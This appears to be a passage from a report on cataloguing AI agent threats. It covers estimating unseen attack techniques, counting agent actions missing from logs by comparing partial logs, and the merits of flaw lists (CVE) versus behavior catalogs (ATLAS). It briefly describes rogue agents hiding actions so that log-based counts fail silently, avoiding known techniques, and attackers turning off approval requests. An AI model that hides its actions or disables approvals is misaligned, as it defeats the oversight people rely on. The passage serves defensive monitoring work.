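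An intrusion also usually involves several techniques, so it matters whether the estimate is per action or per intrusion. Suppose the 200 actions came from ten intrusions, and every technique except the six that appeared once was used in more than one intrusion. The chance that the next intrusion includes a new technique is about 1 in 10 if all six appeared in the same intrusion, and about 6 in 10 if they appeared in six different ones. The estimate per action is 3% in both cases.

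Böhme's results support using these estimates when one model is tested repeatedly, with fixed tasks and tools and enough runs. If the model, tasks or tools change, the estimation has to start again. The results don't support applying a figure from such tests to attackers in general. Böhme also says the method does not apply to testing tools that deliberately take a new path every time. For the same reason, it would not apply to an agent that avoided every known technique. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types seen too few times to be reliable. This may suit defenders better, since a single example is seldom enough to write a good detection rule.

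### Actions missing from the logs

All these estimates leave out actions that nobody recorded. Theodoro tries to count those by comparing incomplete logs. If one log has 80 actions, another has 50, and 40 are in both, the estimated total is

80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

Together, the logs contain 90 different actions, so about 10 are missing from both. In a test with real logging software that Theodoro repeatedly interrupted, the method's 95% interval included the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The method also needed a record of what the agent had changed by the end. With only the two activity logs, the interval included the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

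The method can fail without any sign in the result. When agents ran scripts that the logs recorded as a single action, the interval contained the true value 76% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that left no trace in the final state, it did so only 19% of the time. A rogue agent that hides its actions might cause this kind of selective loss. Theodoro's six conditions for trusting the count therefore have to be checked in the design of the logging system. The method also only counts actions, so it cannot show what the missing ones were.

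### The case for each list, and for both

Supporters of flaw lists can point to OpenClaw. The update stops the token leak for every attacker, human or AI, so nobody has to guess an agent's intent or tell a harmful login from an ordinary one. A fix also works against techniques that no catalog includes, as long as they depend on the same flaw. This argument gets stronger as AI models find flaws faster, if developers can fix them at the same pace.

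Behavior catalogs are more useful than flaw catalogs when there is nothing to patch or nobody knows about the flaw yet. GTG-1002 could have entered through a different flaw and then tried stolen credentials the same way. The sandbox agent needed only a working password. Most of the damage from agents comes from what they do with their access, and behavior entries describe this for all three kinds of harm, even if the existing catalogs describe rogue agents poorly.

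The two lists work best when their entries refer to each other. An OpenClaw owner who reads only the CVE entry will install the update and may think the problem is solved. But an attacker who had already used the leaked token could have turned off the approval requests, and the update may keep the old settings. An owner who also reads the ATLAS entry on configuration changes has a reason to check those settings.
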